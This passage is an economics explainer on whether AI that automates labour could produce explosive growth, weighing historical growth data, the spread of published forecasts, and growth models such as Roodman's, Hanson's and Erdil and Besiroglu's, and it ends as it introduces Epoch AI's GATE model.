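# Are Economists Right to Dismiss Explosive Growth from AI?

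## What explosive growth means and how economists explain growth

Economic growth is the yearly increase in what an economy produces. Economists measure production as gross domestic product (GDP), the inflation-adjusted value of the goods and services a country makes in a year. Gross world product is the total for all countries. Davidson (2021) reports in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, that GDP per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1900 in frontier countries, those with the highest incomes and the most advanced technology. Gross world product grows faster, at about 3% a year, because populations rise and poorer countries catch up.

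Some AI researchers and a few economists argue that machines able to do nearly all human work could multiply the economic growth rate by ten. Most economists do not forecast such an increase. Much of the disagreement arises because people use a few terms loosely.

### Explosive growth, fast growth and singularities

Davidson calls growth explosive when world output rises by more than 30% a year. Others set the threshold at 20%. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use a stricter definition, requiring world output in a given year to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes growth that only restores lost output. If a war cut world output by 30%, a full recovery the next year would count as 43% growth, but the world would be no richer than before the war.

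Growth rates are hard to feel, so it helps to turn them into doubling times.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 15 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 |
| 15% | 5 | 8 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 15 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 |

The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend first deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, then computing the growth rate that implies. Becoming twice as rich in that time, which may sound like a bold forecast, requires growth of 4.7% a year. The economist Matt Clancy, quoted in AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely explosive growth is science fiction*, makes the same point by comparison with history, noting that ten years of 20% growth would bring about as much progress as 90 years at the usual 2%.

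An economy can therefore speed up a great deal without coming near explosive growth. Moll and Imas consider 4 to 5% growth a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years and call even that "massive". Besiroglu points out in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* that double-digit growth has happened many times, but as catch-up growth in countries that could adopt machines and methods already in use elsewhere. Economies at the technological frontier can't grow this way because there are no more advanced economies to copy.

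An economic singularity is a separate, mathematical concept. Suppose output Y follows dY/dt = aY^c, where a and c are constants. If c is 1, the growth rate is constant, but if c is greater than 1, the growth rate rises with output, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. For example, if c is 2 and the first doubling takes 20 years, the next takes 10 years, then 5, then 2.5, and so on. These times add up to 40 years, so output doubles infinitely many times within that period.

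No real economy can do this, and one objection Davidson discusses is that any model that implies it must be wrong. Such a model must eventually be wrong, but an economy could still grow by 30% a year for a decade before running into some limit. That would be explosive growth without a singularity. The impossibility of infinite output is therefore little reason to rule out a decade of 30% growth.

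### Where growth comes from

Growth accounting divides the growth of output among its causes. The usual starting point is a production function, an equation that links output to the inputs behind it:

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

K is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and L is labour. The exponents are roughly the shares of income that go to capital owners and to workers; Erdil and Besiroglu also use 0.7 for labour. A is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour do not explain.

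Suppose that in some year output grows by 2.6%, capital by 3% and labour by 1%. Capital contributes 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 points and labour 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 points. Economists credit the remaining 1.0 point to TFP. Because TFP is calculated as a remainder and not observed directly, it includes the effects of new technology and better management, as well as any errors in measuring the other quantities.

By the same equation, if labour and TFP kept growing at 1% each, capital would have to more than double within a year for output to grow by 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu value the American capital stock at $70 trillion, which is more than two years of American output, so the country could not double it in a year even if Americans consumed nothing. If capital and labour instead kept growing at their usual rates, TFP would have to rise by about 28% in a year. Explosive growth therefore needs either an unprecedented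 leap in TFP or a change in how the economy gets its labour.

The accounting also helps interpret the present boom. Spending on data centres adds to GDP during construction, whether or not AI makes anyone more productive. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate that the buildout alone has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the investment is spent on imports. He thinks a productivity gain is also starting to show, but describes the signs as debatable and not large.

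### Three ideas that the models rest on

**Accumulable inputs.** An input is accumulable if investing output produces more of it. Ovens are accumulable because a bakery can use its profits to buy more of them. But if the bakery still has only two bakers, a fourth oven would sit mostly unused. Economists call this diminishing returns, and it is why investment in capital alone cannot keep an economy growing. The bakery can hire more bakers, but only by taking them from other employers, since higher output does not increase the number of workers. If ovens could run themselves, profits could also buy the equivalent of more bakers, and a shortage of labour would no longer hold the bakery back. Nearly all arguments for explosive growth depend on AI making labour accumulable in this way.

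The **elasticity of substitution** measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* gives the example of shops switching to self-checkout machines when the minimum wage rises too much. If cashiers become 10% more expensive relative to machines and shops respond by raising the ratio of machines to cashiers by 20%, the elasticity is 2. If they raise it by only 5%, the elasticity is 0.5. When the elasticity is below one, each input is essential, so no quantity of machines can make up for having no cashiers.

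The same idea applies to the things people buy. Clothes became far cheaper over the past two centuries, and families bought more of them but spent a smaller share of their income on clothing. The savings went into health care, education and recreation, which still take a lot of human work. A sector can therefore matter less to total growth as it becomes more productive. Jones and Tonetti use the term "weak links" for when the elasticity of substitution among tasks is below one, so that the slowly improving tasks hold back total growth.

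**Level effects and growth effects.** Suppose an employee who normally gets a 2% raise every year receives a one-off raise of 20%. This is a level effect, because her pay is permanently higher but then grows at 2% a year as before. If her yearly raise instead rose from 2% to 3%, that would be a growth effect. She would earn less at first than with the one-off raise, but more after about 19 years.

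Sceptical estimates of AI's economic impact usually describe a level effect, meaning a one-time rise in output. *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), a commentary from Oxford in The Korea Times, supposes that AI doubles productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, which together make up about a fifth of the American and British economies. Total output then rises by 20%. Spread over ten years, this adds 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, and nothing after that. By comparison, a decade of 30% annual growth multiplies output nearly fourteenfold. The calculation works for the AI it describes, but it assumes that AI doesn't affect the other four fifths of the economy and doesn't speed up invention.

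### The spread of published forecasts

The economist Tom Cunningham has collected fourteen estimates of what AI will add to growth. They include estimates from Daron Acemoglu of MIT, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, the OECD, Goldman Sachs and the research institute Epoch AI. Others are by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek, and by Korinek and Donghyun Suh. The table draws on the figures and assumptions in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025).

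| Forecast | Added growth, percentage points a year | What it assumes about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | 0.07 | AI affects 4.6% of tasks within ten years |
| Penn Wharton (2025) | 0.15 | Generative AI, with savings per task rising slowly from 25% to 40% |
| OECD (2024) | 0.25–0.6 | A saving of 30% on the tasks AI can help with |
| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | 0.68–1.3 | Gains like those of electricity or computers, or Acemoglu's formula with other inputs |
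| Goldman Sachs (2023) | 1.5 | AI handles tasks up to a fixed difficulty; no robots |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) | 2.8 | Cognitive workers become 30% more productive, and innovation speeds up |
| Korinek and Suh (2024) | 18 | AI takes over all tasks within 20 years |
| Epoch AI (2025) | 30 | Investment in computing keeps widening the range of tasks AI can do |

The rows do not all measure the same quantity. Acemoglu and the OECD estimate TFP, while Goldman Sachs estimates labour productivity. The two largest figures are total growth rates, so they overstate the addition to growth by two or three percentage points. These differences are far too small to explain a gap of several hundredfold.

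The last column explains much more of it. Acemoglu, the OECD and Goldman Sachs take AI with roughly the abilities it had when they wrote, or a modest extension of them, and estimate how much it saves and how widely firms will use it. Penn Wharton assumes the savings grow slowly. Baily and his co-authors add a lasting increase in growth of one point a year, reasoning that more productive researchers invent faster. Only Korinek and Suh and Epoch AI assume that AI keeps improving until it can do most or all work. None of the low figures assumes human-level AI, so they are poor evidence about what it would do. The high figures are weak evidence about the next ten years unless the progress they assume happens on schedule.

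Epoch AI's figure needs particular care because it comes from a model run with its default settings. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth in the model can pass 20% once AI does 30% of economically useful tasks, but that passing 30% requires AI to do roughly 50 to 70% of them. Ege Erdil, the lead author, has said that he does not personally expect American growth to average 30% over the coming decade.

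AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) finds a similar range, from 0.1 to 30, and traces it to disagreements about which jobs AI can do, how quickly institutions will let firms use it, and whether it can automate invention. It describes Acemoglu's 0.71% and Korinek's 18% as 25-fold apart, but the 0.71% is a ten-year total and the 18% is a yearly rate, so the annual rates differ by a factor of more than 200.

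### Will it arrive, what would it do, and how soon

Economists hold a range of views on explosive growth, and growth theorists have studied the question for years. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) treated AI as the latest form of an automation that goes back more than two centuries, and Erdil and Besiroglu note that some conditions in that paper lead to a singularity. Aghion, with one co-author, also expects about one extra point of growth in the coming decade. Korinek has put his name to growth figures of both 2.8 and 18. Neither economist is contradicting himself, because the debate covers three separate questions: whether AI able to replace human labour will arrive, whether it would cause explosive growth, and how soon all this would happen.

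Economists in a recent survey gave a 14% chance to exceptionally rapid AI progress by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Acemoglu's low estimate also mostly reflects a view of AI progress, since it depends on his judgement about which tasks AI will do well and cheaply within ten years. He is still concerned about the technology, and in July 2026 he signed an open letter that warned of a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*.

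Economists disagree less about what such AI would do than their forecasts suggest. Charles Jones of Stanford, a leading growth theorist, writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that an acceleration is "distinctly possible", though weak links would probably slow it. Philip Trammell and Korinek's 2020 review of the theory, as Erdil and Besiroglu summarise it, found models whose predictions range from a moderate speed-up to infinite output in finite time. Benjamin Jones of Northwestern thought Davidson's 30% estimate implausible, yet he told Understanding AI that robots with human-level minds and bodies could bring "really rapid growth". Basil Halperin, an economist who has studied what interest rates imply about AI, cautioned in the same article that people might choose to work much less because everything would be so cheap. Moll and Imas, who doubt that any of this will happen soon,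 say that nothing in standard growth theory limits growth rates to single digits.

Some of them have bet money on the timing. Moll has bet that American GDP per person will not rise 15% above its previous peak in any year through 2033. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that he pays $80,000 if he loses and collects $20,000 if he wins, so the bet makes sense for him only if he puts the chance of such a rise below 20%. The philosopher Will MacAskill and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel took the other side. Robin Hanson joined Moll's side, although Hanson published a model in 2001 in which machine intelligence lifts growth to around 40% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by the end of the century at about even. Moll and Imas decline to argue about 2080 or 2100, so both pairs could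 be right.

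## Whether two centuries of steady growth are the right baseline

Someone who knew nothing about AI would still have a good reason to take Moll's side of the bet. American income per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820 (Roodman 2020, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*), and Davidson describes growth at the frontier as constant for the past 150 years.

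Those two centuries were full of new technology. Clancy, debating Besiroglu in Asterisk, lists electricity, industrial chemistry and the computer, and says any of them would be hard to find on a chart of American growth. Ramani and Wang, a journalist and an AI researcher, note that trend growth in income per person in the leading economy has never passed 3% a year. They think a forecast far above that needs strong evidence.

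AI automates work, which the light bulb didn't, but machines have taken over human tasks throughout the period. Clancy mentions the cranes that replaced dockworkers and the electronic computers that replaced people who calculated by hand. The displaced workers moved to jobs that machines couldn't do, rising wages made further automation more profitable, and spending on research went up, yet growth stayed at about 2%. So a forecaster who expects automation to speed up growth has to explain why more than a century of it hasn't already done so.

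### Ten thousand years of acceleration

The main answer to this argument is that 150 years is a small part of economic history. Roodman, who worked at Open Philanthropy, puts world output in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion, the output of 4 million people each living on a subsistence income of $400 a year. By 2019 it was $73.6 trillion (both figures are in 1990 dollars). Growth over the whole period averages about 0.09% a year, but output doubled between 2000 and 2019, so growth must have sped up enormously.

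The economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation in 1993. A larger population has more inventors, and everyone can use the ideas they produce. For most of history, better ideas meant more food, which let more children survive, and some of those children had ideas of their own. Because Kremer assumed that population growth kept income per person near subsistence, he could test the theory using only population estimates, which reach back a million years. He found that up to 1960, the population growth rate rose slightly faster than population. By Roodman's account of the estimate, each doubling of population went with a growth rate about 2.3 times as high.

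Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) described the same history as a few long periods of constant growth, each more than a hundred times faster than the one before. The table shows his preferred fit.

| Growth mode | Time for world output to double | Doublings of output during the mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 7.6 |
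| Industry | 6.3 years | more than 9.2 |

If another growth mode followed and the pattern held, world output would double every one to three weeks. Hanson thought such a change might come within a century. His fit has the industrial mode drawing level with farming in 2020, which implies that output should by then have been doubling every 12 or 13 years, but the last doubling took 19 years.

Roodman replaced the separate modes with a smooth curve. In his model the growth rate of world output Y depends on its size:

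growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + a random shock

Here s reflects how much output people reinvest, δ is the rate at which productive capacity wears out, and the shocks represent plagues, wars and lucky inventions. As in the earlier equation for a singularity, growth accelerates if the exponent is high enough, which here means that B is above zero. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by a little under 50%.

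He then ran 10,000 simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE. The fit was good, with actual output mostly staying between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. Running the model forward from 2019 produces an economic singularity, where output becomes infinite, with a median date of 2047 and a 95% range of 2031 to 2063. In the fitted model, the chance that this never happens is about 1 in 10^69.

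In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a plain-language companion to the paper, Roodman reads the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could grow hugely or collapse, not as a literal prediction. When he added natural resources to a related model, the boom used them up and output crashed.

Davidson concludes from this history that accelerating growth was normal for 10,000 years and that the steady growth of the past 150 is the exception. Economic theory gives him some support. The standard growth model, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, produces steady growth because Solow assumed that technology and the workforce grow at fixed rates. Roodman shows that if higher output can increase every input, this kind of model almost never produces steady growth. Economists therefore have a simpler theory of why growth would accelerate than of why it would hold steady.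 A sceptic can fairly reply that growth has held steady even if theory doesn't easily explain why.

### Why growth stopped accelerating

Kremer's loop depends on extra output leading to more people. That link broke in the late nineteenth century, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children.

Suppose a better plough raises a valley's harvest by 10%. In 1500, the valley's population would soon grow by about 10%, and so would the number of people who might improve the plough again. In 1950, the same number of people would eat better and keep their children in school longer. The number of possible inventors would grow only as fast as births, which no longer rose with the harvest.

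One explanation, which Roodman takes from the economist Oded Galor, is that better technology makes education more valuable, so parents raise fewer children and spend more on each. Births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

This accounts for the steady record fairly well. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson explains that in the most plausible models new ideas become harder to find, so even steady growth requires an ever larger population. Under those models, it isn't surprising that growth hasn't risen since 1880. Erdil and Besiroglu add that the same theory implies long-run growth shouldn't be much faster than the fastest population growth, or roughly 3% a year. The theory therefore predicts roughly the limit that Ramani and Wang cite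 as a reason for doubt.

The American figures fit the population explanation less well. Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, but growth in income per person barely changed. Defenders of the explanation can argue that the country compensated by putting more people and money into research and by using ideas from abroad. If so, growth stayed at a steady 2% because two opposite trends happened to cancel out for a very long time. Erdil and Besiroglu also leave room for theories in which institutions, such as secure property rights, matter more than the number of inventors. The population explanation is the best one available, but nobody has shown that it is correct.

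### How far to trust the old numbers

Some researchers doubt the acceleration itself. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, tested the claim that growth is proportional to the size of the economy and rejected it. He also questioned whether figures for the pre-modern economy are good enough to support any such claim.

The data behind these series are uncertain. Most of the series rely on population estimates by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Roodman uses error margins of 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. Later authors often copied or adjusted earlier estimates, so the many published figures confirm one another less than they appear to.

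Figures for income are worse. Roodman had no estimates of world income per person for most dates before 1500, so he filled the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. Historians think Europeans became richer after the Black Death because fewer people shared the same land, but in Roodman's series, world income per person falls slightly in the century of the plague. Another widely used series, by the economist Brad De Long, shows income rising substantially between the years 1 and 1000, while the standard estimates show it falling. Fitting a curve to such data partly tests the assumptions that economists used to fill the gaps.

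Roodman also found an apparent arithmetic error in one of Hanson's sources. Hanson used an estimate of half a million people for about 750,000 BCE, but multiplying the area and population density in the original paper gives nearly ten million.

To check how much such errors matter, Roodman reran his model with every figure lowered by its error margin, then with every figure raised. The median date of the singularity moved only to 2050 in the first case and 2043 in the second. This is reassuring if historians erred in the same direction throughout, but less so if they guessed too high for one millennium and too low for the next, since such mistakes could create or hide an acceleration in the data.

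Roodman made a better reply in the comments under Garfinkel's post. He pointed out that Garfinkel had tested whether B equals 1, as Kremer's estimate roughly implies, but growth accelerates at any value above zero, including Roodman's estimate of 0.55. Rejecting 1 therefore doesn't show that growth was steady.

Roodman's own results seem to fit his smooth growth curve less well than Hanson's account, in which growth rose in a few jumps. When Roodman fitted his model to data up to 1700 and used it to predict output in 1820, actual output landed at the 95th percentile of the predictions. He repeated the exercise for 1870 and 1913, using all the earlier data each time, and output was again above the 90th percentile. Since 1990, output has been persistently low relative to the model's predictions. This pattern looks like a jump in the nineteenth century followed by growth slower than the curve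 predicts.

The dates produced by these curves also move around a good deal:

- In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to population and, apparently as a joke, announced that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.
- Hanson fitted a smooth accelerating curve for comparison with his modes, and it reached infinity in 2004.
- Roodman's date is 2041, 2047 or 2060, depending on whether he includes the earliest estimates and how many recent years he uses.
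- Hanson's preferred fit puts the start of the next growth mode in 1976 or 1996, both in the past when he published it. Another of his fits allows 2032 or 2066.

The direction of change is more reliable than any of these dates. Holden Karnofsky had used the accelerating pattern in his own arguments about AI. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, he concludes that the pattern is a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the data, which seems about right.

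Even the modern data fit more than one growth curve. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, finds that TFP rises by a roughly constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, reach the same conclusion with other statistical methods. Suppose TFP starts at 100 and gains one point a year. It grows by 1% at first, but by only 0.5% once it reaches 200, a century later. Had it kept growing by 1%, it would have reached 270. If TFP is additive, 2% is too high a baseline for income growth, because extending the past century's trend implies that percentage growth will gradually slow. Yet Philippon also finds rare breaks in the distant past when the yearly gain changed, so even his account includes occasional accelerations.

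### Forecasting outside the range of experience

A more basic objection to Roodman's curve is that a trend can't be used to predict anything unless its cause continues. Roodman anticipated this objection, and compares his work with a well-known early model of the coronavirus epidemic, which critics faulted for fitting a curve to past outbreaks without representing how the virus spreads. He defends his equation as a special case of the growth models that economists teach.

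This shows that the equation is respectable, but not that it still applies. The best explanation for the curve is that higher output led to more people, which it no longer does. Extending the curve to 2047 assumes that something has replaced that link. AI might do that, but the data from 10,000 BCE onwards can't show that it will. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?*, presents the model as a fair answer to people who call a large acceleration unprecedented, but not as a way to predict when advanced AI will arrive.

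The 2% trend has the same weakness. Throughout those 150 years, new workers and inventors came only from the birth of more people. Besiroglu argues in Asterisk that this is why electricity and computers did not accelerate growth. They helped people work but could not fully replace them, so labour still could not be built up through investment. AI that could do everything workers and researchers do would make that possible, which it was not in any year of the steady record.

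It doesn't follow that growth would then explode. Clancy warns that growth models leave out a great deal, and that an omission that doesn't matter at 2% growth might be decisive at 20%. He also points out that none of the earlier accelerations came from a sudden influx of intelligence. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that forecasts of explosive growth apply economic models outside their tested range. A sceptic who expects 2% growth in an economy with automated labour is also extrapolating, though this is easier to miss because the forecast looks ordinary.

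### What counts as a similar case

Many people try to settle the matter with a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases, but the answer depends heavily on which cases they choose.

World growth has accelerated sharply twice in about 10,000 years, with farming and with industry. If every century is equally likely to bring another such acceleration, the chance is about 2% per century, or 0.3% over the next 15 years.

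Counting doublings of output makes sense if a larger economy tries out more ideas. On Roodman's figures, world output doubled about 15.5 times between 10,000 BCE and 2019. Growth accelerated twice in that period, which implies a chance of about 13% per doubling. At 3% growth, output doubles about four times in a century, so the chance of at least one acceleration is 1 − 0.87^4, or 43%. At 2% growth, output would double about three times, and the chance would be 34%. Over the next 15 years at 3% growth, the chance is roughly 8%.

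The same two events give either 2% or 43%, depending on the calculation, and two events are too few for a precise estimate either way. "Acceleration" here means any change on the scale of farming or industry. Neither calculation shows whether growth would reach 30%, or how many decades that would take. In Hanson's fit, the change to farming was fairly sharp, but the change to industry was still under way after two centuries.

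If we count only the modern period, there have been no accelerations in 150 years. This is weaker evidence against a future acceleration than it sounds. If accelerations came at random, once a century on average, there would still be a 22% chance of going 150 years without one. Counting technologies instead of years doesn't give much stronger evidence. If electricity, chemistry and computers had each had an independent one-in-four chance of permanently raising growth, the chance that none of them did would be 42%.

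**Conditioning on automated labour** means estimating how growth would change if AI could do nearly all human work. No past period meets that condition. The closest is the long period before 1880, when higher output increased the workforce and growth accelerated. But the workforce grew through births, the acceleration took thousands of years, and the data are poor. People who accept this framing still disagree. Assuming AI automates the vast majority of tasks, Besiroglu puts the chance of a decade or more of explosive growth at 65%, and Clancy at 10 to 20%.

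Besiroglu thinks it about 80% likely that AI matching human abilities will arrive this century, which makes his overall forecast 52% (0.8 × 0.65). If Clancy accepted the 80%, his overall figure would be 8 to 16%, well below Besiroglu's but still several times the 2% that comes from counting years. The historical base rate is of little further use to a forecaster who already has a view about automated labour.

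The steady record justifies scepticism about the common argument that AI will cause explosive growth because it is as important as electricity or the computer. Those technologies changed daily life, but growth stayed at about 2%. The record also gives reason to doubt that growth will rise much if AI takes over tasks gradually, at the pace of earlier machines, while people do the rest. For AI of that kind, 2% remains a sensible baseline, though a decade of income growth well above 3% in a frontier country that was not recovering from a slump would be strong evidence against it. The record cannot rule out explosive growth from AI that replaces nearly all human labour, because no economy in it has had such technology.

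## How automated labour could produce explosive growth in a model

History offers no direct test, so the case for explosive growth has to rest on models. The simplest one uses only three numbers: the share of output people save and invest, the output each dollar of capital produces, and the rate at which capital wears out.

### Growth when machines can do all the work

A model economy invests 25% of its output. Each dollar of capital produces 33 cents of output a year, and 5% of the capital wears out. Investment adds 8.3% (0.25 × 0.33) to the capital stock each year. Subtracting the 5% that wears out leaves growth of 3.3%.

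If the workforce and technology stay the same, this growth soon fades. With exponents of 0.3 for capital and 0.7 for labour, as before, doubling the capital raises output by only 23%. A dollar of capital then produces about 21 cents a year. Annual investment is then 5.1% of the capital stock, barely enough to replace what wears out, so growth almost stops.

Now suppose machines can do everything that workers do. Part of the investment buys robots and computers that run AI, so the workforce grows along with the factories. Doubling the capital doubles output, and each dollar of capital goes on producing 33 cents. Output then grows at the same rate as capital, for as long as people keep saving:

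growth rate = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation rate

Economists call this an AK model, because output is simply capital, K, multiplied by a constant, A.

| Saving rate | Yearly output per $1 of capital | Growth per year, with 5% depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $0.33 | 3.3% |
| 50% | $0.33 | 11.7% |
| 25% | $0.70 | 12.5% |
| 50% | $0.70 | 30% |
| 25% | $1.40 | 30% |

Automating production therefore need not cause explosive growth. In the first row, machines do all the work and the economy grows about as fast as the world economy does today, but without needing new technology or more people. Reaching 30% growth takes much more saving, capital that is much more productive, or both.

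A saving rate of 50% would be extreme, but Erdil and Besiroglu note that some East Asian countries have reached 40%. AI might also change how much people save. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the theory, describes a model in which only young workers save. Robots push down their wages, so they invest less and the economy later shrinks. In practice, people who live off capital tend to save more than people who live off wages, so a shift of income towards capital would more likely raise saving.

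The argument also requires machines that can build more machines. Trammell and Korinek explain this with a model by Mookherjee and Ray, in which robots can do every job in ordinary factories but making robots still takes people. Robots then raise output to a higher ceiling, where growth stops. Growth lasts only if a robot working in a robot factory can produce more than one robot's worth of labour.

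### What an AI worker costs

After automation, the output from a dollar of capital depends heavily on the price of an AI worker, meaning the equipment that does one person's job. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the price at which growth would reach 30%.

They start from the American economy of 2019, when $70 trillion of capital and 180 million workers produced about $20 trillion, or 29 cents per dollar of capital. They then replace the workers with computers and split investment between computers and other capital to maximise growth. The table applies their formula to three prices.

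| Cost of one AI worker | Yearly output per $1 of capital | Growth with 20% saving, before depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | $1.51 | 30% |
| $50,000 | $0.65 | 13% |
| $150,000 | $0.30 | 6% |

Their central estimate of the cost of an AI worker is $15,000. They assume that AI software would need as much computation as a human brain, which they estimate at 10^15 operations a second, and that computing costs what it did in 2023. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, which they consider high but possible, an AI worker costs $150,000 and growth falls from an explosive 30% to a fast but familiar 6%.

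Growth could be faster or slower than Erdil and Besiroglu calculate. They report that the cost of computation halves about every 2.5 years, which would make it ten times cheaper in a little over eight years. AI might also need less computation than a brain does. But their calculation leaves out robot bodies. If every AI worker needed a modern industrial robot, which they price at around $100,000, growth would be about 7% instead of 30%, though many jobs need no body. The calculation also leaves out the rise in chip prices that would follow if everyone tried to buy AI workers at once.

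Depreciation matters more here than in an ordinary economy because computers become obsolete quickly. If capital lost 30% of its value each year, the economy would have to save 40% of its output to grow by 30%. A lag between saving and investment would also slow growth. In Erdil and Besiroglu's example, it cut growth to roughly 60% of its former rate. They regard this as a modest correction, but it would reduce 30% growth to about 18%.

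An AI workforce can thus produce explosive growth without any new ideas, provided the workers are cheap. Hanson's 2001 model is an early version of this argument. In Trammell and Korinek's account of it, the cost of capital halves every two years. Robots can do human work from the start, but nobody buys them while people are cheaper. Once robots cost less than wages, growth jumps from 4.3% to 45% a year (Erdil and Besiroglu put the second figure at 40%). The rate then stays constant because land is fixed and the cost of capital keeps falling at the same pace.

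### Why ideas make growth accelerate

A machine can work in only one factory at a time, but every factory can use the same design for a better machine. An economy that doubles its factories and its workers can therefore double its output without inventing anything. If it also doubles its research, it gets better designs, so output more than doubles. Economists call this **increasing returns to scale**.

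If AI can do research, an economy can increase its research by investing its output. As the economy grows, it funds more research, which improves technology and raises the output from each dollar of capital. The same saving rate then produces faster growth.

Based on a study of the American economy by Bloom and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu say that when research effort grows by 1%, technology eventually grows by about 0.32%. At that rate, doubling the inputs to research raises productivity by 25%. In an economy where AI does everything, each doubling of capital would therefore make the growth rate about 25% higher, before depreciation.

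Trammell and Korinek give the exact condition for this kind of acceleration, building on an example by Aghion and colleagues. It depends on two numbers:

- a is the percentage by which output rises when the accumulable inputs to production rise by 1% and technology stays the same.
- r is the percentage by which technology eventually rises when the accumulable inputs to research rise by 1%.

If a + r is greater than 1, growth accelerates until output becomes infinite at a finite date, an economic singularity. Growth is constant if the sum is exactly 1 and gradually slows if it is less than 1. Erdil and Besiroglu derive the same condition.

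To see why, suppose the capital stock grows by 10%. Output then grows by a × 10% directly and by a further r × 10% through better technology. Because people invest a constant share of output, capital later grows by the same percentage as output, and the process repeats. The table shows four rounds, each lasting as long as the economy takes to adjust.

| What AI automates | a | r | Growth in successive rounds |
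|---|---|---|---|
| Research only | 0.3 | 0.32 | 10%, 6.2%, 3.8%, 2.4% |
| Production only | 1 | 0 | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% |
| Both | 1 | 0.32 | 10%, 13.2%, 17.4%, 23% |
| Both, but fixed resources account for 10% of production | 0.9 | 0.32 | 10%, 12.2%, 14.9%, 18.2% |
| Both, but fixed resources account for 40% of production | 0.6 | 0.32 | 10%, 9.2%, 8.5%, 7.8% |

Automating research alone is not enough at these values, because human workers still limit production. In a revised version of their review, Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude that fully automating production would greatly raise growth by itself, while automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

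The row for automating only production assumes that technology stands still. If human researchers keep improving it, each dollar of capital slowly produces more and growth keeps rising, though output never becomes infinite. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I growth explosion, and they call a true singularity Type II. A Type I explosion can be slow. If technology improves by 1% a year, the economy that saves 25% and starts with 33 cents of output per dollar of capital needs about 140 years to reach 30% growth.

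Even an economy on course for a singularity might take a long time to grow explosively. If AI automated both production and research in that same economy, with r at 0.32, output would at first grow by 4.4% a year. Growth would reach 30% after about 45 years, and output would become infinite about 12 years later. This assumes that technology responds to extra research immediately, so the real wait would be longer. If AI workers cost $15,000 each, growth could instead be near 30% almost from the start. In these models, the cost of AI workers largely determines how soon growth becomes explosive, and the returns to research determine whether it keeps accelerating.

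### Erdil and Besiroglu's third driver and their odds

Erdil and Besiroglu name three drivers of explosive growth: increasing returns, a fast-growing AI workforce, and a large level effect that happens quickly. The level effect could occur even if people remained essential.

Suppose AI can do 90% of tasks at almost no cost, and people move to the remaining 10%, which then have ten times as many workers. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that output would rise a hundredfold if the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.5. Growth would average 58% a year if this rise took 10 years, 26% if it took 20, and less than 10% if it took 50.

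They consider this their weakest argument. It assumes a practically unlimited supply of AI labour, but they estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers. If AI increased the work done on each task only tenfold, output could rise at most tenfold, even with every task automated. The elasticity is also uncertain, because they take their range from studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which may differ from how easily one task replaces another.

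They put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at even after allowing for nine counterarguments, including regulation and shortages of land and energy. *Explosive Growth from AI*, Epoch AI's short summary of the paper, puts the odds at "perhaps slightly better than even". They say that if AI that can replace human labour arrives this century, explosive growth is "about as likely as not", which they define as a probability of 33 to 66%. Even at the top of that range, overall odds of 50% would require at least a three-in-four chance that such AI arrives.

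They also call any estimate below 20% unreasonably low for a world where AI can do most or all tasks. Clancy's estimate of 10 to 20% is at or below that threshold. His doubts are largely about what the models omit, so the algebra alone can't prove him wrong.

### Epoch AI's GATE model

The calculations so far take the saving rate and the cost of AI as given. Epoch AI's larger Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, described in *GATE* (2025), calculates both, along with the pace of automation.

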